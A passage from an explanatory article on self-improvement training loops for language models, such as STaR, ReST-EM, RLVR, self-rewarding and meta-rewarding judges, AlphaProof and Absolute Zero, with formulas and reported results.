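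The arithmetic experiments show that solving some problems can help a model learn to solve others. GPT-J began with less than 1% accuracy on sums of two-digit numbers and almost none on longer ones. Without hints, it generally did badly on sums of one length until it did well on sums one digit shorter, but with hints it could learn several lengths at once. After 16 rounds, STaR reached 89.5% accuracy across sums of one to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 answers without reasoning.

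The loop needs some initial success. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not get started even on arithmetic.

### What the filter does to the policy

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model writes solution y to problem x. Let r(x, y) be 1 if the checker accepts the solution and 0 if it does not. The chance that a single sample is correct is the total probability of all the acceptable solutions:

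p(x) = Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x, y).

The chance that the model writes a particular solution and the checker accepts it is π(y|x) · r(x, y). Dividing this by the chance that the checker accepts a sample at all gives the distribution of the accepted solutions:

π′(y|x) = π(y|x) · r(x, y) / p(x).

Training on many accepted solutions moves the model towards π′, just as training on its unfiltered output moves it towards a copy of itself.

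Suppose the model writes correct solution A 4% of the time, correct solution B 1% of the time, and something wrong the other 95%. Then p is 0.05, and the filtered data consist of 80% A and 20% B. Both correct solutions are now 20 times as common, but A is still four times as common as B. A correct solution that the model never writes is still absent from the data, because the filter only removes mistakes.

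A model that fitted π′ perfectly would always solve this problem, so a second round on the same problem would have nothing to add. The loop can continue because training on one problem also changes the model's chances on others, as with the longer sums in STaR. If the program takes n independent samples, the chance that a problem yields at least one correct solution is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance that one sample is correct | At least one correct in 8 samples | Lead over a single attempt, in percentage points | At least one correct in 32 samples |
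|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 29 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 63 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 50 | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | 10 | over 99.9% |

If each sample has a probability p = 0.05 of being correct, eight samples yield usable data for a problem about 34% of the time. If training on other problems raises p to 0.2, the figure rises to 83%. The number of samples, the checker and the training method are the same in both cases, so the better policy alone accounts for the extra data. At p = 0, the problem never yields data, however many samples the program takes.

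In expert iteration terms, a single attempt is the apprentice, and eight attempts with a checker are the expert. The expert's lead first grows and then shrinks as the policy improves, because there are few correct answers for the checker to find when the model is hardly ever right, and few mistakes left to correct when it is nearly always right.

The last column of the table shows that 32 samples from the old policy yield data about as often as eight from the improved one, so more sampling might explain some of the loop's gains. A fair test has to give the original policy the same number of attempts as the loop.

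### ReST-EM and a test with equal sampling

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, ran such a test on PaLM 2, a family of Google models. Their method, ReST-EM, treats the loop as expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure with two alternating steps. The first forms the filtered distribution π′ from the current policy, and the second fits a new policy to π′. If both steps are exact, together they never reduce a lower bound on the log of the success probability. As with the policy improvement theorem, this guarantee does not cover a large network trained on a limited number of samples. It also does not cover problems outside the training set.

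ReST-EM sampled 32 solutions for each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 64 for each of 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. It kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the data. Like STaR, it started each round of training from the original model.

On MATH, the method raised test accuracy by 6.34 percentage points for the largest model and 5.94 for a smaller one. Most of the improvement came in the first round. On APPS, test results got worse in the second round, although accuracy on the training problems kept rising by similar amounts each round. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since APPS has about a third as many training problems as MATH.

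In the equal-sampling test, the base model generated three times as many solutions and was then trained on them in a single round. The resulting model scored 40.3% on MATH, compared with 41% after the ordinary loop's second round and 41.9% after its third. Each round of the loop also started training from the base model, and had fewer sampled solutions to train on. The loop probably scored higher because its later policies supplied better data.

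But the margin is small, and Singh and colleagues could not afford to repeat the runs. In another experiment, training on 4,000 questions gave a slightly lower score than training on 2,000, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

In a second experiment, the small PaLM 2 model learned more from the large model's solutions than from its own. Singh and colleagues think this is because the large model had solved more of the training questions. But a better solver doesn't always produce better training data. When they trained a model on one solution per question for the same roughly 5,000 questions, its own correct solutions worked better than solutions written by people. They hypothesize that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would write.

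### Whether the training adds abilities

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 rely on a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It updates the policy continually and usually makes wrong solutions less likely as well as correct ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably.

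The dispute began with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model could solve only the first.

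Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models did better than their base models with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. This happened in several model families, on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128.

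Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it solved by hand, and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. In a check of only two problems, the base model also gave high probability to solutions written by the trained model. They concluded that the base model bounds what RLVR can achieve, whereas imitating a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning.

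An exact filter would never make a solvable problem unsolvable, so the losses must come from the way training approximates it. If each sample has probability p = 0.02 of solving a problem, eight samples will include no correct solution about 85% of the time. Training on easier problems changes the same weights and can lower p further.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls for large k but dispute the implications. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, taking eight samples per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the success rate is probably around 1/8, and 256 attempts are practically certain to include a correct answer. Further training on that problem can make the model more reliable but can hardly raise its pass@256, so an overall decline could hide gains on other problems.

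Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, average accuracy on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Updating the model only on problems with no correct sample raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests. This works because the method penalises wrong solutions. When eight solutions to a problem all fail, training makes those eight less likely and leaves more probability for everything else, including correct solutions. STaR and ReST-EM discard failures, so such a problem provides no training signal. GRPO, a common form of RLVR that compares each solution's score with the others for the same problem, also has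 no signal when all the scores are equal.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues then gave most of the weight in training to these unsolved problems. On the AIME 2025 competition, pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On most of the tests, their method was slightly less accurate than GRPO on single attempts. They used only one training set and models of one size.

Another reply, made by Liu, Diao and colleagues in *ProRL* (2025), is that most training runs are too short and too narrow. They trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks and reported that it solved some problems its base model failed on every attempt. Longer training alone probably does not explain this, because Chen, Zheng and colleagues saw the opposite effect when they trained for longer on a single problem set.

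Part of the disagreement is about what "new" means. A model with a 0.001 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so repeated failure does not prove that it could never solve the problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing words at random would produce a correct solution given enough attempts. By that standard no solution is ever new, so it is more useful to ask whether a model can find a solution in a practical number of attempts.

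Small improvements on familiar steps can greatly raise a model's chance of completing a long solution. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model completes the solution about 12% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues for a mechanism of this kind, in which training on solvable sub-tasks builds reasoning paths that the base model lacked. However, *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that reinforcement learning often needs a base model that already gives good solutions enough probability.

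Studies of the networks' internal activity also give mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that have no measurable role in reasoning early in training but have one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes the distribution of outputs but not the internal representations of errors in arithmetic reasoning. The two results concern different features, so both can be true.

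Whether an ability is new or was just very rare makes no practical difference to a loop that trains on its own solutions. A problem whose success rate rises from one in a million to 12% starts to produce training data. But with 128 samples per problem, the base model in the Minerva comparison would supply solutions to more problems than its trained successor, even though the successor is more accurate on a single attempt.

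### Collapse under a valid reward

In some runs, further training also destroys the gains. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on programming problems, rewarding it only for code that passed its tests. Lin used REINFORCE, which Anthony and colleagues had compared with expert iteration in Hex. The model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. These figures come from a single run, but shorter runs with several random seeds showed the same rise and fall.

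The type of problem and the reward stayed the same throughout, so a change in either did not cause the collapse. Lin suggests that training first strengthened useful behaviour and then narrowed the policy around brittle patterns that had happened to earn rewards.

A model restarted from step 50 of the run had a success rate of 81% after 20 more steps, while one restarted from step 150 had fallen to zero. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy did not prevent such collapses. In three successive stages of 50 steps each, runs with a strong penalty peaked at 94% or higher but finished every stage at 10% or lower.

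Over chains of ten 20-step stages, GRPO finished with an average success rate of 20.7%, compared with 11.8% for REINFORCE, but its success rate still fell by about 17 percentage points between the peak and the end of each stage. Keeping the best version from each stage and stopping the next stage soon after its expected peak raised REINFORCE's success rate to 22.2%. AlphaGo Zero's gate had a similar purpose.

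### AlphaProof

A solution can also match the answer key even when its reasoning is wrong. On CommonsenseQA, a random guess is right 20% of the time. When Zelikman and colleagues made the sampling more random to collect more solutions, they got more right answers with wrong reasoning, and worse models. Singh and colleagues left out STaR's hints for a similar reason.

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, avoids this problem because it checks every step of a proof. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system built on Lean and modelled on AlphaZero.

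In AlphaProof, a position is the list of statements that remain to be proved, and a move is a tactic, a command that changes this list. The proof is complete when the list is empty. For example, to prove a formula for every whole number n, the system might choose induction. Lean then replaces the statement with two others, the case n = 0 and the step from n to n + 1. As in AlphaZero, a network guides a tree search through the possible moves.

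Learning this way takes a very large number of statements to prove, but people had written relatively few in Lean. So the team used a language model to translate about 1 million ordinary mathematics problems into about 80 million Lean statements. The translator's first attempt was right about 60% of the time. A faulty translation can still be useful, because Lean can check a proof or disproof of the statement as written. AlphaProof searches for proofs and disproofs, trains on the ones Lean verifies, and uses the improved network in its next searches.

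For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues training after it receives the problem. It tries to prove many variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and trains on the proofs it finds before returning to the original. If its chance of proving the original directly is close to zero, more attempts produce no data, but it may be able to prove some of the variants. Training on those proofs can raise its chance of proving the original, much as training on shorter sums helped STaR learn longer ones.

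At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, it solved four, earning a score equivalent to a silver medal. Google DeepMind's *Breakthrough models AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solve advanced reasoning problems in mathematics* (2024) reports that some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. People had translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. According to a Nature Asia press release (2025), the researchers noted limits on other kinds of difficult problems.

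AlphaProof is closer than STaR to the original form of expert iteration because its expert is a tree search. The extra training on variants also gives the system some control over its own data, since the target problem determines what it trains on, but the designers decided in advance how it produces the variants and learns from them.

### Game search as a teacher of language models

Self-Play Search Distillation, which Molfetta and colleagues published in September 2026, uses expert iteration to teach a language model, but the model itself takes no part in the iteration. Separate networks from the MuZero family first learn four simple board games, including Connect Four, through self-play. The researchers then freeze these networks and have them keep playing, searching 50 continuations per move. A program replays the moves to check them, then turns the searches into written explanations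 of the chosen move, an alternative and the consequences of each.

In the most successful version, the language model writes its own answer to a position. A frozen copy of the model, given the search explanation, then assigns a target probability to each possible next word. As in DAgger, the model being trained therefore learns in the situations its own choices lead to.

Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6 after training only on board games. A control model, trained the same way but with a simple rule-based player as the teacher instead of search, scored 33.9, so search accounts for at most 2.7 of the 12.5 points gained. The difference was larger in games that neither model had trained on, where the search-trained model won 45% and the control won 35%.

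The gains also depended on which language model was trained. Qwen3-8B improved from 48.3 to 51.4 with its step-by-step thinking mode off, but only from 74.9 to 75.0 with it on. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 19.5 to 19.2. Because the language model never improves the game-playing expert that teaches it, these experiments measure how much a fixed teacher helps and cannot show whether a better language model would produce a better teacher.

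### Better data under the same rule

ReST-EM suggests that a later policy can produce better training data than an earlier one. The same base model did slightly better when trained on data from later rounds than when trained on three times as many samples from the first policy. But the advantage depends on the problems and the sampling budget. On APPS, another round made the results worse. After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model may also solve common problems more often but lose rare solutions that an earlier model could still have produced.

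The standard loops do not change their own procedure. The policy influences which problems enter the training data, because only solved problems yield accepted solutions, but researchers set the acceptance rule and the training method. Lin tested an automatic controller that recorded how each stage of training went, decided whether to reuse or reject that stage's settings, and adjusted its own threshold for detecting a collapse. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the controller raised the final success rate from 4.9% to 9.5%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The controller revises parts of the procedure, but it follows rules that Lin wrote. SEAL, a later system, uses ReST-EM to train a model that writes its own training updates.

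The gain per round can grow at first, as it did with STaR once the model had learned short sums and could start learning longer ones. Afterwards it usually shrinks, and under REINFORCE it can become sharply negative. It shrinks partly because the list of problems is fixed. In the experiments by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, the share of training problems that the model solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. By then, most of the computing went into problems from which the model could learn little.

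## Language models that judge their own answers

For many requests, such as improving a letter, no program can check a language model's answer the way Lean checks a proof. Developers usually train a separate reward model on people's comparisons of answers, freeze it, and train the language model to score well on it. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the language model score its own answers instead. Because the policy and the evaluator share weights, each round of training changes both.

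### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 3,200 instructions with answers written by people, and on 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. To make the judging examples, they had a model score answers that people had already ranked, and they used only the evaluations that agreed with the human ranking. The result was the first model in the series, M1. Each round then has four steps:

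1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer three times, and the program averages the scores. A fixed judging prompt offers one point for each of five criteria, such as relevance and clarity.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a pair, and the model trains to prefer the higher-scoring one. The program discards the pair if the scores are equal.

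M1 judged the 3,964 pairs that turned it into M2, and M2 judged the 6,942 pairs that turned it into M3.

The training method in the last step is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Let π be the model in training and π₀ a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before training. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻,

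loss = −log σ( β · log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] ).

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β, which Yuan and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how close the model stays to the reference. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63. The formula doesn't include whether the judge was right, so if the judge picks the worse answer, training makes that answer more likely.

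The rejected answers mattered. When Yuan and colleagues trained only on answers with full marks, much as STaR trains only on correct ones, they found no setting that helped.

### Better answers and slightly better judgments

| Measure | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as judge | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench, a test of conversation, out of 10 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
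| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Pairs of answers ranked as people ranked them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Full rankings that matched people's exactly | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

The answers improved in both rounds, and a small blind comparison by the researchers was consistent with GPT-4's verdicts. But the average answer more than doubled in length between M1 and M3, and judges tend to give longer answers higher marks, so length may explain part of the gain. Performance in mathematics did not improve. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes this as a general weakness of the earlier self-rewarding methods and has the model judge each step of a solution instead.

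The last two rows measure part of the improver directly, which the studies of Go and Hex did not do. The model became better at judging even though the loop added no new examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this happened because the model became better at following instructions in general, including instructions to judge an answer.

The improvement is small, though. The test set seems to contain about 190 prompts and perhaps 500 pairs of answers, so a rise of three percentage points is about 15 pairs. The human-ranked examples had already raised accuracy from 65.1% to 78.7% before the loop began. The wording of the judging prompt mattered even more, since the model that scored 65.1% agreed with people on only 26.6% of pairs when given a different prompt.

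Yuan and colleagues also ran the loop from a model that had not seen the judging examples. This model answered instructions about as well as M1 but judged much worse, and after two rounds it was far behind. Most of its scores were 4 out of 5, which left only 541 usable pairs in the first round. The better judge made the loop more productive, partly by supplying more data. But M1 judged better because of human rankings, so the comparison doesn't show that the loop's own small gains in judging have the same effect.

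### Training the judge

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes an attempt to train the judging skill deliberately. Besides answering and judging, the model acts as a meta-judge, which compares two of its own judgments of the same answer and picks the more accurate one. For each prompt, the program selects the answer whose scores vary most across 11 judgments. The meta-judge compares those judgments in pairs, and the program uses the results to compute an Elo rating for each. The highest- and lowest-rated judgments become a DPO pair, and the model trains on these pairs along with the usual pairs of answers.

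The researchers ran four rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and trained the judge only in the first two. They compared this run with ordinary self-rewarding from the same starting point. Both runs used a rule that favoured shorter answers among those with similar scores, and the win rates below are corrected for length.

| Round | Win rate, self-rewarding | Win rate, meta-rewarding | Agreement with people, self-rewarding | Agreement with people, meta-rewarding |
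|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 61.5% | 63.0% |

Before the first round, the model won 25.5% of comparisons and agreed with people on 63.2% of pairs. By the end, both versions judged human-written answers no better than at the start. But both versions' agreement with GPT-4 on the model's own highest- and lowest-scoring answers rose from 61.7% to about 64.5%. One explanation in the paper is that the model's answers had become less like the human answers in the test.

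Judge training probably helped, but the evidence is uneven. The runs were less than a point apart after round 3, and most of the final difference appeared in round 4, two rounds after judge training had stopped. The researchers also changed the strength of the length rule between rounds and used different settings in the two runs. The judge in the self-rewarding run shares the weights that training updates, so that run is not a frozen-judge control either.

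### Whether the loop is recursive

In a July 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues call self-rewarding the first widely noted "genuinely recursive training loop" because both the policy and the reward signal improve. Luo and colleagues describe it more cautiously, saying that training changes the evaluator but not the judging prompt or the training recipe.

In the notation of Luo and colleagues, self-rewarding changes e, the part of the learning procedure that evaluates outcomes. They acknowledge in their comparison of methods that a self-judging system could improve its procedure this way. Researchers could test this by having M2 write answers and training two copies of M2 on them, one with M1's scores and the other with M2's. If the copy trained with M2's scores ended up better, the change of judge would have improved the procedure. Yuan and colleagues always replaced the writer and the judge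 together, so their results cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

Recursion also requires the improver to get better at revising the procedure. In plain self-rewarding, the judge changes as a side effect of training on answers, and no component selects those changes. Meta-rewarding adds a meta-judge, which selects the judgments that the next judge will imitate. Luo and colleagues count anything that edits an evaluator as an improver, so the meta-judge qualifies. The meta-judge also changes with every update.

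However, the meta-judge seems to have got worse. It preferred the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time in the second. The judge learned to give higher scores, and its average for a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5. As scores get closer to the maximum, they distinguish less well between good and mediocre answers. So Chen and colleagues describe the loop's structure fairly, but in the one version with an improver in the narrow sense, one round of training made that improver more biased.

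### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model could gain from its own judgments before any training on them. Let f be the model that answers and g the model that judges. J(f) is the average quality of f's answers by the true standard, such as the share that match an answer key. Let f[g] stand for f's answers after reweighting by g's scores, for instance by discarding every answer below a threshold. The generation-verification gap is

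gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f).

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and its judge accepts 90% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 54 right ones and 20 wrong ones. The share of right answers rises from 60% to 73% among those accepted, so the gap is 13 percentage points. If the judge accepted 90% of both kinds, the share would stay at 60% and the gap would be zero.

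The gap corresponds to the expert's lead in expert iteration, with the judge replacing search. Song and colleagues show that one round improves the model by at least the gap, minus any loss from fitting the reweighted answers imperfectly.

The example also shows why the loop stalls. If the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, a model that fits the 74 accepted answers perfectly will write only answers that the judge accepts. The gap in the next round is then zero, although 27% of the answers are still wrong. Those errors will remain unless the judge changes, whereas an answer key would have removed them in the first round.

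In self-rewarding, the judge does change, so the gap could in principle reopen. Song and colleagues tested this on school mathematics with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, each judging its own answers in every round. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed for all sizes. The models also became less likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts, as in the experiments with reinforcement learning on checked answers. Song and colleagues suspect that the judge fails to recognise rare correct answers, so training can settle on a common wrong one.

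Their single-round measurements show when a model can improve this way at all:

- The smallest models mostly had no positive gap on mathematics, even when they solved some problems.
- For a given model's answers, a larger judge gave a larger gap. For a given judge, a stronger model's answers gave a smaller one, because its mistakes were harder to detect.
- On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point for all the Qwen-2 models. A model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either.
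- On 4×4 sudoku, only the largest models benefited. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of puzzles, and filtering by its own judgments raised this by 17 points. The 7B model gained nothing, although checking a sudoku is much easier than solving one.

With some judging methods, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement rose steadily with the computing power used in pretraining. A better base model may therefore improve more in each round. But that advantage comes from pretraining, and the larger models exhausted their gaps about as fast as the smaller ones.

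### Equations for the slowdown

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the slowdown with two equations. They measure ability by uncertainty, meaning how improbable a model finds its own answer. The solver's uncertainty, S, is the average for a single answer. The verifier's uncertainty, V, is the average for the answer the model selects from several, and it is normally lower. With G = S − V and t the number of passes through the data,

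dS/dt = −α(kG − b) and dV/dt = −β(kG − b).

The constants α and β set how fast the solver and the verifier improve, while k and b describe how the gap drives both of them. If α is larger than β, the solver catches up and the gap shrinks exponentially:

G(t) = b/k + (G(0) − b/k) · e^(−k(α−β)t).

Both abilities then level off because the gap between them, which drives the improvement, shrinks. A larger initial gap leads to a better final solver. If β were larger than α, the verifier would pull further ahead and the same equations would predict accelerating progress. Sun and colleagues assume that β is not larger, and their measurements of several small models support this. For Phi-4-mini, exponential curves fit the results well over ten passes of training, and accuracy on the MATH training problems rose from 30.3% to 45.1%.

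Adding answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, raised this result to about 46.2%, and it made little difference whether they were added early or late. With these answers, Llama-3.2-3B gained more on MATH but lost slightly on GSM8K.

A model can be confident and wrong. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives its own answer. In a simple case, an exact update with β = 1 squares each answer's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. If there are only two answers, one right and one wrong, the right answer rises to 69% if it starts at 60%, but falls to 31% if it starts at 40%. This kind of reward strengthens whatever the model already favours, so it helps only where the model is more often right than wrong.

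### Scores that rise without accuracy

A judge's scores can also rise without any improvement in the answers. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) had Qwen3-8B write solutions to hard mathematics problems, then criticise and revise them for up to 20 rounds. With an untrained judge, the scores kept rising while accuracy stagnated, even without any updates to the weights.

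Their remedy relies on mistakes being easier to find with the correct solution at hand. They show one copy of the model a reference solution and have it criticise an attempt. They train a second copy to produce the same criticism without seeing the reference. On problems that the original model solved less than a fifth of the time, the trained judge raised accuracy after 20 rounds of revision from 20.6% to 27.4%. The reference solutions come from outside the loop, so the judge learns to find errors from more than its own judgments.

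Wu and Raghunathan then tested whether a better judge also makes a better teacher. They took a model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it to revise its solutions in response to criticism. The reward still depended on the correct answer.

| Training | Accuracy on the first attempt | Accuracy after 20 rounds of revision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning only | 23.7% | 30.4% |
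| Further training with the model's own criticism | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Further training with the trained judge's criticism | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The first-attempt scores are more relevant here because no judge takes part in producing them. Most of the gain came from training with criticism of any kind, and the better judge added only 1.4 points. This is close to a comparison of matched learners, but it covers one round of training and uses a judge that had learned from reference solutions.

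### Repeated training without learning how to train

Companies often update a language model through a series of DPO campaigns, each with its own data and settings. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated post-training is not Self-improving*, asked whether such a pipeline learns anything about how to run the next campaign. They call the failure to do so "scientific amnesia". The model may keep its existing skills while the pipeline repeats settings that failed before or has to rediscover ones that worked.

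One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on programming problems in chains of three training campaigns. Each later campaign started from the previous campaign's model and used that model as the DPO reference. Before each campaign, a strategy proposer chose settings such as β, the learning rate and the number of steps. The study compared five proposers and scored answers by running the code, so the model did not judge its own answers.

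| Proposer | Best score in campaign 1 | Best score in campaign 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.500 | 0.438 |
| Fixed, cautious schedule | 0.562 | 0.688 |
| Best settings from similar past campaigns | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| Bayesian optimisation from past results | 0.562 | 0.500 |
| Language model with a memory of past campaigns | 0.688 | 0.625 |

Four of the five chains got worse, including all three whose proposers learned from past results. The one that improved followed a schedule that did not depend on results. Lin and colleagues conclude that the pipeline kept updating its models but gained no reusable knowledge of how to improve the next model.

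The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Each chain ran only once. The scores move in steps of one sixteenth, and three of the four declines are a single step. Each score is the best score on a batch during training, and there was no separate test at the end. The first campaign used easy problems and the later ones used hard and medium problems, so harder problems could explain some of the decline.

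Two follow-ups changed the ranking. In one, the campaigns covered different kinds of problem, and only the language model with a memory improved, though two of the five chains did not finish. In the other, which ran each proposer up to three times on the original sequence, the proposer that reused past settings did best on average, but no two proposers differed by more than chance could explain. Lin and colleagues therefore do not claim that any proposer is better than another.

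The frozen-knowledge control of Luo and colleagues would be a more direct test. Two copies of a proposer would each choose the settings for training the same model, but only one copy would have the proposer's record of earlier campaigns.

### Teaching, procedure and rate with a learned judge

A later model is probably a slightly better teacher during the first rounds. M3's judgments agreed with people's a little more often than M1's did. Wu and Raghunathan also found that a model's criticism became marginally more useful after reinforcement learning on mathematics, when both versions criticised the same model's solutions. No one has tested this directly by training matched learners on the judgments of an earlier and a later self-rewarding model. The advantage may also be temporary, since the meta-rewarding judge's agreement with people peaked after its second round.

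The loop changes part of its own procedure, because a weight update can alter which answers the model judges to be good. In AlphaGo Zero and STaR, the standard for a good result stayed the same. The judging prompt, the rule for forming pairs and the DPO loss still stay as the researchers wrote them. An update can also make the judge worse, and the loop has no outside standard to detect this.

The rate of improvement held up for only a few rounds. M2 and M3 each gained about five points in win rate over their predecessors, and their judging accuracy rose by 1.7 and 1.3 points. In the longer self-rewarding run on Llama 3, the last three rounds added 3.5, 4.5 and 0.6 points. The work on the generation-verification gap suggests this slowdown is typical. A reliable checker does not guarantee acceleration either. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a model trained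 on externally checked answers improved in both rounds. One run seemed to speed up on the harder problems, but repeating the training with other random seeds did not reproduce the speedup.

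## Language models that set their own problems

In the self-rewarding loop, the model judged its own answers, but a separate, fixed model wrote the prompts. Some newer systems also train a model to write the problems. One role, the task-setter (also called the proposer, challenger or conjecturer), writes problems, and another, the solver, attempts them. A task-setter could in principle keep supplying new problems of the right difficulty after a fixed list would have run out of useful ones.

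### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model in both roles on small Python programs. A task consists of a program, an input and the output that the program gives for it. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one. There are three kinds of task, each hiding a different part:

- Deduction: the solver sees the program and the input 5, and has to predict the output, 11.
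- Abduction: the solver sees the program and the output 11, and has to find an input that gives it.
- Induction: the solver sees a few inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. Python then tests it on pairs the solver has not seen.

For the first two kinds, each round goes as follows:

1. The model reads some of its earlier tasks and writes a new program and input.
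2. Python runs the program twice. The system discards the task if the program crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives two different outputs. Otherwise, the output completes the task.
3. The model attempts the task, and Python checks its answers.
4. Training updates the shared weights with the rewards for both roles.

The model does not need to know the answer to its own question, because Python works it out. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for proposing the task is

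r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1.

The reward for a task is zero if the solver always or never gets it right, and otherwise one minus the solver's success rate. A success rate of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.5, a rate of 0.25 gives 0.75, and one success in eight attempts gives 0.875. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest tasks that the solver ever gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

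The loop began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Zhao and colleagues then compared the results with those of models trained on tasks that people had written or selected. The scores below are averages across coding and mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Before training | After Absolute Zero | Best model trained on human-curated tasks from the same start |
|---|---|---|---|
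| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |

The score of 50.4 was the highest in the comparison, 1.8 points above the best model trained on curated tasks. But that model started from the ordinary Qwen model, and Absolute Zero did slightly worse when it started from the same one. On mathematics alone, the best model trained on curated problems scored 45.8 and the best Absolute Zero model 39.1. So self-set coding tasks can compete with curated ones, but whether they produce better results depends on the starting model and the test.

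Rewarding the proposer raised the score only slightly. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver role, the ordinary model scored 45.4 instead of 46.8. Because the two roles share weights, training the solver also changed the proposer. The 1.4-point difference therefore measures the effect of rewarding the proposer, not the effect of having a better one.

### R-Zero

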